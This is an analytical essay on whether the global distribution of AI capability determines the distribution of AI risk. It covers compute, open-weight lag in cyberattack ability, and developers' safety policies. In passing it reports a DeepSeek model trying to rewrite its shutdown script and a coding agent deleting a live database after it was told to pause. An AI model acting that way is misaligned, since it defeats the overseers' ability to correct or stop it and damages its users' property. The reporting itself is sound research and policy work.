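# Does the global distribution of AI capability determine the global distribution of AI risk?

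## What does it mean for AI capability to determine AI risk?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It can write software, answer expert-level science questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Few organisations can build one. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) attributes 59 of 2025's notable AI models to institutions in the United States, 35 to China and 13 to the rest of the world. Private firms built 91% of these models, so they make many of the decisions about safeguards, which are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans that stop or detect harmful use.

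The effects of AI spread much further than the ability to build it. The panel reports that in a few weeks of testing in 2026, one new model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for being unusually secure, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that processes video on computers worldwide. Anyone who finds such flaws can repair or exploit them, and the people affected may live in countries that had no part in building the model.

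A small number of actors, most of them in two countries, make AI systems whose dangers could appear anywhere. The claim that capability determines risk could mean that it determines where a disaster starts, who could have prevented it, or who gets hurt. A person can accept one of these ideas and reject the other two. The view that the danger lies where the capability does, and that everyone else can only wait to see what the holders do, may therefore be partly right.

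### Closed and open-weight models

How much control developers keep over a capability depends on how they release it. Users can reach a closed model only through a service its developer controls, so the developer can watch for harmful requests, ban accounts, patch the model or withdraw it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the learned parameters, or weights. Nobody can monitor or recall all the copies, and a user can fine-tune the model (train it a little further) until it no longer refuses harmful requests. People have already fine-tuned thousands of text models for this purpose, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

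The United Nations panel rated a developer's ability to limit misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient" for closed models and "almost none" for open-weight ones. Users still trick closed models into giving harmful answers. Open weights also have advantages. They spread power and let outside researchers study safety, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges. A country that runs its own copy can also keep sensitive data at home without fear that a foreign supplier will cut it off. The best open-weight models trail the closed frontier by only several months.

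### Misuse, loss of control and racing

Lawmakers and researchers use very different thresholds for "catastrophic" risk. A 2025 California law sets the threshold at more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets it at more than a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. Under either definition, three kinds of risk dominate the discussion.

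Misuse occurs when a person, group or state deliberately uses a model to cause harm, for example by writing malware or designing a pathogen. It requires access to a capable model, which is much easier to get than the means to build one.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. This could begin on the developer's own computers, before anyone outside the company has used the model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out that researchers disagree about which abilities a system would need and at what level those abilities would become dangerous.

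Racing is competition between developers or states that pushes each to release systems sooner and with less testing than it otherwise would. It increases risk mostly by making misuse and accidents more likely, and it requires at least two competitors.

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks in three anonymous rounds in late 2025. Assuming no new precautions, the experts on average gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and competitive dynamics about 17%. These are opinions about events with no precedent, and the interval around the first figure is wide, from 15% to more than 27%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classifies risks differently. It groups loss of control with ordinary unreliability under malfunctions, and has a separate category for systemic risks such as effects on the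 labour market.

### Three claims in one sentence

The *origin claim* is that AI catastrophes will start with the actors that hold advanced capability. The *control claim* is that those actors decide how much safety there is. The *harm claim* is that the damage will fall mainly in the places that hold advanced capability. Three invented cases illustrate that none of these claims follows from another.

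Suppose a company in a leading AI country loses control of its newest model. A foreign regulator had dictated the model's tests and safeguards, because the company needed access to that regulator's market. The model does most of its damage to power grids on another continent. In this case, the origin claim is true and the other two are false.

The control claim can hold by itself. Suppose criminals in a country with no AI industry pay for access to a closed frontier model and use it to attack a neighbouring country's water utilities. Neither the attackers nor the victims have advanced capability of their own, but the attack goes ahead only because the developer chose weak filters.

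Finally, suppose a group takes an open-weight model well behind the frontier, removes its safeguards and uses it to attack banks in the leading AI country. No one with advanced capability launched the attack, and no one with it could have switched the model off. The losses fall on the country with the frontier laboratories, so only the harm claim is true.

The origin claim is more useful if an event "starts" with whoever's act or failure set it off. If the attack in the second case instead started with the developer, who built the tool, then so did any harm that involves a frontier model, and the claim no longer helps anyone decide where to look. "Hold" can also be read too broadly. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has a copy as complete as the developer's, so if the best models were all open, everyone with enough computing power would be a holder. The origin claim would then be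 true almost by definition, so it is useful as a guide only while some actors hold a capability that others lack.

There is already some reason to treat control over AI separately from harm caused by it. Saeri and colleagues asked experts who was most vulnerable to each AI risk and who was most responsible for addressing it. The experts named AI users and the general public as most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose models, governments and regulators as most responsible. They judged firms that supply computing power and data to be the least vulnerable. Economists call it moral hazard when the people who could act to prevent harm are not the people who would suffer it. Competition makes the problem worse because a developer that slows down bears the loss itself, while everyone shares the benefit.

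That finding does not transfer directly to countries, because the experts compared roles, and a country with frontier developers also has users and a general public. Their scale of responsibility also mixed who *can* reduce a risk with who *ought* to, and the control claim is only about who can.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI the terms that people who manage floods and epidemics have long used to separate a danger from the damage it does. A *hazard* is the source of danger, such as a model that helps an attacker or one that escapes control. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that lets a hazard do damage. *Exposure* is the degree to which a hazard reaches the people, systems and institutions of a given place.

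Ireri and colleagues use malaria as an example. In 1955 the World Health Organization began a global eradication programme that used much the same method, sustained spraying, nearly everywhere. It succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa. The disease was the same there, but exposure was greater and health systems were weaker, and they still had patients to treat while the money went to eradication. In 2021 malaria was the fourth most common cause of death in Africa and outside the top five on every other continent. Ireri and colleagues conclude that the planners probably focused on the hazard, when the harm also depended on exposure and weak health systems. One historical case cannot prove that the same is true of AI, but it shows that the same hazard can lead to very different outcomes.

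*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows international risk management standards in defining a risk source as anything that, alone or in combination, can give rise to risk. By this definition, a capability such as skill at cyberattacks is a source of risk, not a risk in itself. A model's tendencies, its tools and permissions, and the setting in which people use it are also risk sources. Most frontier developers nevertheless rely on capability thresholds, taking extra precautions when a model reaches a set level of performance. Older industries set limits on the risk itself. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold is a stand-in for such a limit, and it leaves out factors such as how many attackers there are and what they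 want.

The risk from an AI system also depends on the setting in which it is used. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes a small accident from July 2025, in which an AI agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause changes. The platform responded by, among other things, separating live databases from the ones developers use for testing. This limits what the agent's mistakes can affect without making the agent less capable.

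There is still a good argument for watching capability first. Developers can measure it before release, and a model that cannot help design a pathogen poses no risk of that kind to anyone, however fragile their hospitals are. The pathogen example shows that capability has to exist somewhere before there is a risk, but not how the risk is divided between places.

### A formula, for illustration only

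A simple formula keeps the parts separate. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities in it:

R_j = Σ_i (H_i × E_ij × V_j)

R_j is the risk to country j, measured as expected loss per year. H_i is the number of hazardous events that start with actor i in a year. E_ij is the fraction of those events that reach country j. V_j is the loss country j suffers from each event that reaches it. Σ_i sums the product over all actors i.

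In an example with two countries and invented numbers, Country A holds all the advanced AI capability, and all 10 hazardous events each year start there. Five of them reach A and the other five reach Country B. An event that reaches A causes one unit of loss, while one that reaches B causes three, because B has weaker hospitals and older computer systems.

| Country | Events starting there | Events reaching it | Loss per event | Risk |
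|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 3 | 15 |

In this example, the origin claim is true because every event starts in A, but the harm claim is false because B has no capability and still bears three quarters of the total risk. The two countries would face equal risk only if events reached A three times as often as B, 7.5 times a year compared with 2.5.

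The control claim is partly true. If A improves its safeguards and halves the number of events, its own risk falls by 2.5 and B's by 7.5, so A pays for a precaution that mostly benefits B. But B could achieve the same reduction in its own risk without A's help, by halving its loss per event with better hospitals and updated software.

The harm claim could be true if losses are measured in dollars and false if they are measured against what each country can bear. Ireri and colleagues imagine the same $200 billion disaster in Kenya and in the United Kingdom. In Kenya, the loss would be about 150% of a year's output and twenty times the country's foreign reserves. In the United Kingdom, it would be about 6% of a year's output, and the government could borrow to cover what its reserves did not.

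The formula also has faults that changing the unit would not fix. It treats its terms as independent, but they affect one another. In a race, the number of events that start with one developer depends on how fast its rivals move, and a single open-weight release can both add new actors to the sum and widen exposure. If humans lost control of AI so completely that humanity died out, every country would lose everything, so there would be no distribution to compare. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object on similar grounds to the idea that a more capable AI simply means greater danger, and to any universal equation that multiplies capability by a list of other factors, since misuse, accidents and competition cause harm in different ways. Putting real numbers into the formula is harder still. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk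 Modeling*, explain that the methods used by nuclear engineers assume that the ways a system might fail can be listed in advance, which is not true of AI systems in open-ended settings.

### What evidence would bear on each claim

Records of who caused each serious incident, and with which model, would help test the origin claim. The claim gains support if attackers mostly use the newest closed models or if the worst failures happen inside frontier companies, and loses support if attackers manage with older open-weight models. How quickly capabilities spread also matters, because a claim about a few holders no longer applies once there are many. But the existing records are weak. Ziosi and colleagues warn that many incident databases depend on voluntary reports and may over-represent incidents that caught the public's attention.

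To test the control claim, we can check whether harm falls when one developer tightens its safeguards, or whether the people causing it switch to a less careful developer's model. The claim would be weakened if outsiders could change what developers do, for instance if one country's law changed how a company in another country tests its models. It would also be weakened if defences in the receiving country prevented much of the damage by themselves.

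Testing the harm claim requires data on each country's losses, both in absolute terms and relative to what the country can absorb, and evidence on whether safeguards work equally well everywhere. The United Nations panel reports that models give unsafe answers more often in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. It also cautions that most evidence on the effects of AI comes from high-income, English-speaking settings, so the count of losses in a poorer country may be low only because nobody recorded them.

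## Who holds advanced AI capability, and how fast does it spread?

A country or company can have advanced AI capability in four senses. It may own the computers that train models, have built the best models, have enough computing power to run a strong model that someone else built, or only use one through a service. The United States leads in owning the computers and building the models, with China behind it. The ability to run or use someone else's model has spread much further.

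Which sense matters depends on the hazard. Only a handful of laboratories could lose control of a new frontier model, as the origin claim implies, but anyone with access to the model could misuse it.

### Computing power

Developers train and run large models on specialised chips, and a big data centre holds more than a hundred thousand of them. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100 equivalents, named after a chip made by the American company Nvidia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates this figure by dividing a chip's peak operations per second by the H100's. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100, and Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 count as about 2.5 each.

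In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite photographs to estimate the computing capacity of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia. They calculated how much heat each building's cooling units could remove, and therefore how much electricity the computers inside could draw, then used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips the buildings probably held. Their estimate was about 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Of the other Chinese sites they reviewed in depth, only two were likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, roughly 14 times Horinger's capacity.

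Horinger is now about as large as the world's largest AI data centre was in August 2024, a Google site with 80,000 H100 equivalents. The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since then, according to Epoch AI, the research group that published Cottier and Bye's estimate. Horinger kept up with that pace between June 2025 and August 2026, growing from 19,000 H100 equivalents to 81,000. But Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects only 141,000 by early 2028.

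National totals are harder to estimate. According to Cottier and Bye, Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Each chip is equivalent to 0.76 H100s, so together they equal about 690,000 H100s, or about three fifths of Colossus 2's computing power. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia.

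Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips, in addition to Huawei's. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, about nine times the power that the computers at Horinger draw. Other Nvidia chips serve Chinese companies from abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that one firm ran such chips in Malaysia for Alibaba. Any total for Chinese computing power based on Huawei's sales is therefore too low, and the location of chips is a poor guide to who uses them.

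### The best models

The best Chinese models are behind by much less than the roughly two years that the size of the largest data centre alone would imply, though the exact gap depends on the test.

祁 (2026) reports scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis in the Chinese column *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 65, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each scored 62. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 47 and ranked twelfth. It had ranked fourth under the previous version of the test, before Artificial Analysis added real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning and more questions that it keeps private in late October.

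祁 thinks the new version is fairer because people now want models that can work alone for a long time and solve hard problems, and the older tests hid a gap in those abilities. That seems plausible, and private questions are also harder for a developer to train towards. But the model fell eight places without changing, which is a reason to distrust any single ranking, including the new one.

American companies hold the most capable models, but a Chinese company made the most capable open-weight model, meaning one that anybody can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on another Artificial Analysis index, designed to keep a common scale over time. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 had 368 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323, which put it about three months behind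 Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Running a model and using one

A downloaded model is useless without a computer large enough to run it. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, based its November 2026 model GLM-5.4 on one with 750 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone fill 750 gigabytes. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing them takes about ten H100s. That is far more memory than a laptop has, but a small company can rent that many GPUs, and they are a tiny fraction of what a frontier developer owns.

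Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it lacked the computing power to meet demand (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). The company still planned to publish the model's weights within days. Krywko points out that this made commercial sense, since other companies could then run Kimi K3 on their own computers and spread it much further than Moonshot could. A chip shortage may therefore help a capability spread by giving its developer a reason to release the weights.

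Much of the computing power that runs Chinese models is American. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a platform. Hsiao (2026) describes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* how American developers have also built products on Chinese open models.

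Figures for actual use are patchy. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, report that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for its customers, was handling more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026. (A token is a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes.) That was twice what OpenAI had handled daily in late March through its service for software developers. The comparison overstates Fireworks' relative volume, because the dates are months apart and OpenAI's figure leaves out ChatGPT, but open models are clearly now used for a great deal of work. Cloutier and colleagues think this is new. In their view, nobody did anything of economic value with DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese open-weight model that caused a sensation in January 2025, whereas Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks for which customers pay Anthropic.

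A strong model can be free to everyone and still reach few users. In late 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the best Chinese model at its release. In its first month, people downloaded it from the model-sharing site Hugging Face less than a twentieth as often as they downloaded gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in its first month. Yet gpt-oss scored lower on seven of CAISI's eight tests. Downloads are a crude measure of use, since one company can download a model once and serve it to a million people.

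### How capability spreads

The simplest way for an AI capability to spread is through an open-weight release. Within a few weeks, a capability held by one company can become available to everyone who can rent the chips to run the model.

*Distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another, takes more work. The copying developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and tasks, records the answers, and throws out the poor ones. It then adjusts the weights θ of its own model to make the remaining answers more likely, which usually means minimising

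−Σ log p_θ(y | x)

where x is a question, y is the stronger model's answer, p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the weaker model would give that answer, and the sum runs over all the recorded pairs. The copier saves much of the cost of finding out what a good answer looks like. It does not get the weights, however, and it learns only from the behaviour that its questions bring out. It also needs continued access, which the stronger model's developer can try to block.

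There is some evidence that distillation has helped Chinese developers. One anonymous source told The Business Times that Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule in November 2026 partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. But one person's account of one delayed model cannot show how much of Chinese developers' progress came from distillation.

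tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the help that American models give to Chinese researchers. They argue that the current gap matters less than the gap there would be if American companies slowed down. A follower that mostly copies would have less to copy and would slow down as well. One that mostly relies on its own research would catch up. The same lag of three months is compatible with either, so the lag alone cannot show how much control the leaders have.

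Stealing a model's weights would spread capability faster than any other route. Weights are a file, and a thief who copies it has the whole model, possibly before its developer has released it. The filters and monitoring that run on the developer's servers do not come with the file. The thief still needs chips to run the model, which limits the most valuable thefts to states and well-funded groups. Thefts are hard to count because neither the thief nor the victim has much reason to announce them.

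Developers also arrive at the same methods independently, or by reading each other's papers and hiring each other's staff. 祁 credits much of China's rapid progress up to 2025 to better algorithms, model designs and training efficiency, which made up for weaker access to chips. Z.AI says that a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 perform as well as models three or four times as large. Guarding files or closing accounts cannot stop methods from spreading this way. Following is also easier than leading, because once one laboratory has shown that something works, others know that looking for a way to do it is worth funding.

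Finally, the cost of a given capability falls, so people who could not afford it last year can afford it now. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gives examples in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On hacking tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released four months later, cost $6.12. The gap between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at 28 cents, was much wider. A long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These are advertised prices, which may differ from what the computing costs, and V4-Pro did not get as far into the network as the Claude models. Still, prices this low will not deter many attackers.

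### How far behind are open-weight models at hacking?

The *lag* is the time between a frontier model's release and the release of an open-weight or foreign model that performs as well. AISI measured the lag in cyberattack capability by giving open-weight models the same tests as earlier closed models and finding the closed model with the most similar results.

One part of the study consisted of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, exploiting websites and breaking cryptography. Eighteen were suited to someone with a technical background but little experience in security, 25 to an apprentice, 19 to a practitioner and 8 to an expert with at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models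 of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack by itself. In AISI's simulated network, "The Last Ones", the attacker starts with a foothold in a company's systems and has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 also matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled.

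AISI found an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The 4-to-7-month range fits GLM-5.2 well but slightly understates V4-Pro's lag. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then.

AISI acknowledges several limits to the study. It did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models, so their real lag may be slightly shorter. It treats the network result as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there were fewer simulated networks, and because a model that stalls may lack either the hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan. The networks had no defenders and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-run company. Since this applies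 to open and closed models alike, the comparison between them is more reliable than the absolute results.

However, a second test, published the same month and run jointly by the British institute and CAISI, concluded that Kimi K3 was significantly below the most recent frontier models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model is told about a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. The most serious outcome is *arbitrary code execution*, in which the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The best models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

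On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, whereas the two strongest closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

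Of the two open-weight models, Kimi K3 looks much further from the frontier, even though it did better than GLM-5.2, which had reached only step 11.

The two studies' results differ mostly because they measured different things. AISI's July study looked for an earlier closed model of equal skill, while the joint test compared Kimi K3 with the best models available at the time. The frontier had jumped in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. If Kimi K3, released in mid-July, was four to seven months behind, it matched closed models from between mid-December and mid-March, before that jump. It could therefore be no more months behind than GLM-5.2 and still fail every task that only the April models had learned to do.

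The choice of tasks also widened the gap. Only 8 of AISI's 70 short tasks were at expert level, while arbitrary code execution is the hardest stage of every task in ExploitBench. A count of complete successes also leaves out partial ones. On ExploitBench's overall score, which gives credit for earlier stages, Kimi K3 had 32% and GLM-5.2 had 24%. The testers could run only a few tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, so their estimate of its general hacking ability is based on this benchmark alone and has a wider margin of error than the others.

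Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, but in one run it completed all of them. That run matters because an attacker who can make ten attempts needs only one to work. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it a way in.

### Is the lag growing again?

Raschka measured general ability rather than hacking. For each open-weight model, he measured the time from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public. The table shows his results next to AISI's.

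| Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | General | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 130 days |
| Several, January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking, short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking, short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking, simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | General | 95 days |
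| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | General | 175 days |

These figures do not show the lag growing. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November 2026, was closer to the frontier on release than Kimi K3 had been in the summer. A Mozilla estimate from September, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, is similar. All of these figures may underestimate the lag, because closed developers can have a model for some time before they release it.

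Press coverage of China's prospects became more pessimistic at the end of November. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months, partly because of export controls and the crackdown on distillation. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company's usual six months between major releases could grow to a year or more if it lost access to overseas computing power.

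A longer interval between releases would increase a developer's average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last, because the lag grows until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when its weights appeared and 93 days behind on 3 December, 29 days later. If a developer's models are L months behind at release and it releases one every T months, it is L + T/2 months behind on average and L + T months behind just before the next release. With L at two months, increasing T from six months to twelve would raise the average lag from five months to eight and the maximum from eight to fourteen. This would affect users of open models less than it would affect Moonshot, as long as other developers kept releasing models in between.

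The gap in ability can also widen while the lag in months stays the same. If the frontier advances faster, a three-month lag represents more progress. 祁 expects something like this, because American companies increasingly use their best models to speed up research on the next ones. A follower with weaker models would gain less from the same method.

On balance, the measured lag had not grown by early December 2026, but there were good reasons to expect it to grow in 2027. Raschka's index measures general ability, so the improvement from Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro does not show that the lag in hacking shrank too.

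### What a lag gives defenders

AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. When a closed model can find a new class of software flaw, defenders with access to it can search their own systems first. They have until a comparable open-weight model comes out to write fixes and persuade people to install them. After that, attackers can use the same ability without a developer monitoring them.

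AI capability jumped in April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared, and the results prompted international warnings to act quickly. If open-weight models had followed at the usual lag of four to seven months, the time to prepare would have run out between August and November. AISI made no such forecast, and cautioned that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat the jump. Kimi K3 had not repeated it in July. A sensible defender would still have treated August as the deadline, since preparing too early does little harm compared with preparing too late.

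A four-month lag leaves little time to find and fix software flaws. A model may now find a flaw in a few hours, but a fix protects only those who install it, and hospitals and water utilities often run old software that they cannot easily take offline. The lag also helps an organisation much less if it has no access to the closed model or no staff who could use it, and it does not protect against an attacker who gets past the closed model's safeguards.

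The lag in hacking is a poor guide to the lag in other abilities, and AISI warns against using it as one. CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking show how uneven a single model can be. On one set of mathematics problems, it did not lag behind OpenAI's GPT-5, scoring 93.1% to GPT-5's 91.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

The same lag also helps more against some dangers than others. A software company can release a patch within days of learning about a flaw, so four months may be enough to fix the worst flaws. If the new capability were help with designing a pathogen, four months would not be enough to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine for everyone. And if a developer lost control of a new model on its own computers, the lag would not help, because the accident could happen before any other company had a similar model.

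## Do developers in different countries take different precautions?

A Chinese open-weight model can be more dangerous than an equally capable American closed model released four months earlier. Its developer may have tested it less or trained it to refuse fewer requests, and cannot withdraw it once the weights are released. Large differences in precautions between developers would support the control claim, because they would mean that whoever holds a capability decides how much safety comes with it.

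The leading American models are mostly closed and at the frontier, while the leading Chinese models mostly have open weights and are some months behind. An apparent national difference in precautions may therefore come from how a company releases its models, or from how dangerous those models have become.

### What developers publish about safety tests

SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the firm could match published safety results to only 31 of them. Nine models (1.1%) had results available at or before launch. The firm did not find any safety disclosure for 813 models.

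The small number of results at launch is especially worrying for open-weight models, because the developer can't act on a bad result that appears later.

But the count measures only what the companies published, and they could have tested their models privately. It also averages about 95 models per company, so it must include many minor models, and a company that published results only for its flagship models would score badly. It goes back to 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Most importantly, it covers only Chinese companies, so it cannot show whether American companies do better.

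Some testing also happens outside the companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes a scheme in which Chinese developers could register their models for safety tests in June and July. CAICT, a state-backed research institute, would then issue certificates and publicise the results.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) scores American and Chinese developers on the same scale. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. No Chinese company made the top three in December 2025, but reviewers praised several practices that resulted from Chinese regulations, which include binding requirements to label content and report incidents. Reviewers also found that China's Z.AI and America's xAI had begun to share more about how they assess risks, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did. Even so, they thought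 that companies' disclosures neglected important risks and that companies' outside reviewers were not truly independent.

The gap was clearer in frontier safety policies, the documents in which companies set out their capability thresholds. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, and none was Chinese.

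Nationality, or something that goes with it such as regulation or pressure from other governments, seems to explain this better than distance from the frontier or open release. South Korea's Naver, Canada's Cohere and G42 of the United Arab Emirates all had policies, even though their models were less capable than DeepSeek's. Meta had a policy even though it had published the weights of its Llama models.

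Chinese researchers were studying the same dangers despite the lack of published policies. The newsletter Import AI describes a study of about 100 pages in which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested around 20 Chinese and Western models. The researchers' concerns and findings were much like those of Western laboratories.

### Kimi K3's safeguards

A written policy does not stop an attacker, so it matters what a model does when someone asks it for help with an attack. In UK AISI / CAISI's hacking tests in July 2026, the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

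The American models' safeguards were switched off for these tests, so the result shows that Kimi K3 would help with an attack, but not how often a public American model would. To compare them fairly, testers would have to send the same harmful requests, including some disguised as innocent ones, to the public version of each model.

Better safeguards would have made little difference for long, because Moonshot planned to publish the weights within eleven days of releasing the model. Moonshot's most important safety decision was whether to publish them.

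### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for making that decision. According to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), a Chinese news report, the policy covers "systemic risks", DeepSeek's term for what others call frontier risks, the large-scale dangers of frontier models. The four risks are cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that manipulation includes large-scale persuasion and deception, and that loss of control includes models that copy or improve themselves.

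DeepSeek offers its models through its website and an API for software developers, and it also publishes weights for download. Under the policy, each route needs its own approval, so a model safe enough to offer online may still be too dangerous to release openly.

The guardrails on DeepSeek's servers do not come with the weights, so the company will test a model without guardrails in all four risk areas before publishing its weights. About a week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, reported that a DeepSeek model had tried in a test to rewrite the script that would shut it down. According to ChinaTechNews, the model did this 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them.

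DeepSeek then places the model in a tier for each risk area by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and leading closed models at the time. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that an overall benchmark ranking does not decide the tier. A model with unremarkable general ability could therefore be in the top tier for cyberattacks.

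| Tier | Capability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model but below the frontier | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and a red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin |

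A red-line analysis compares the risk remaining after precautions with the most risk DeepSeek will accept. The red-line categories come partly from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai laboratory wrote together. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

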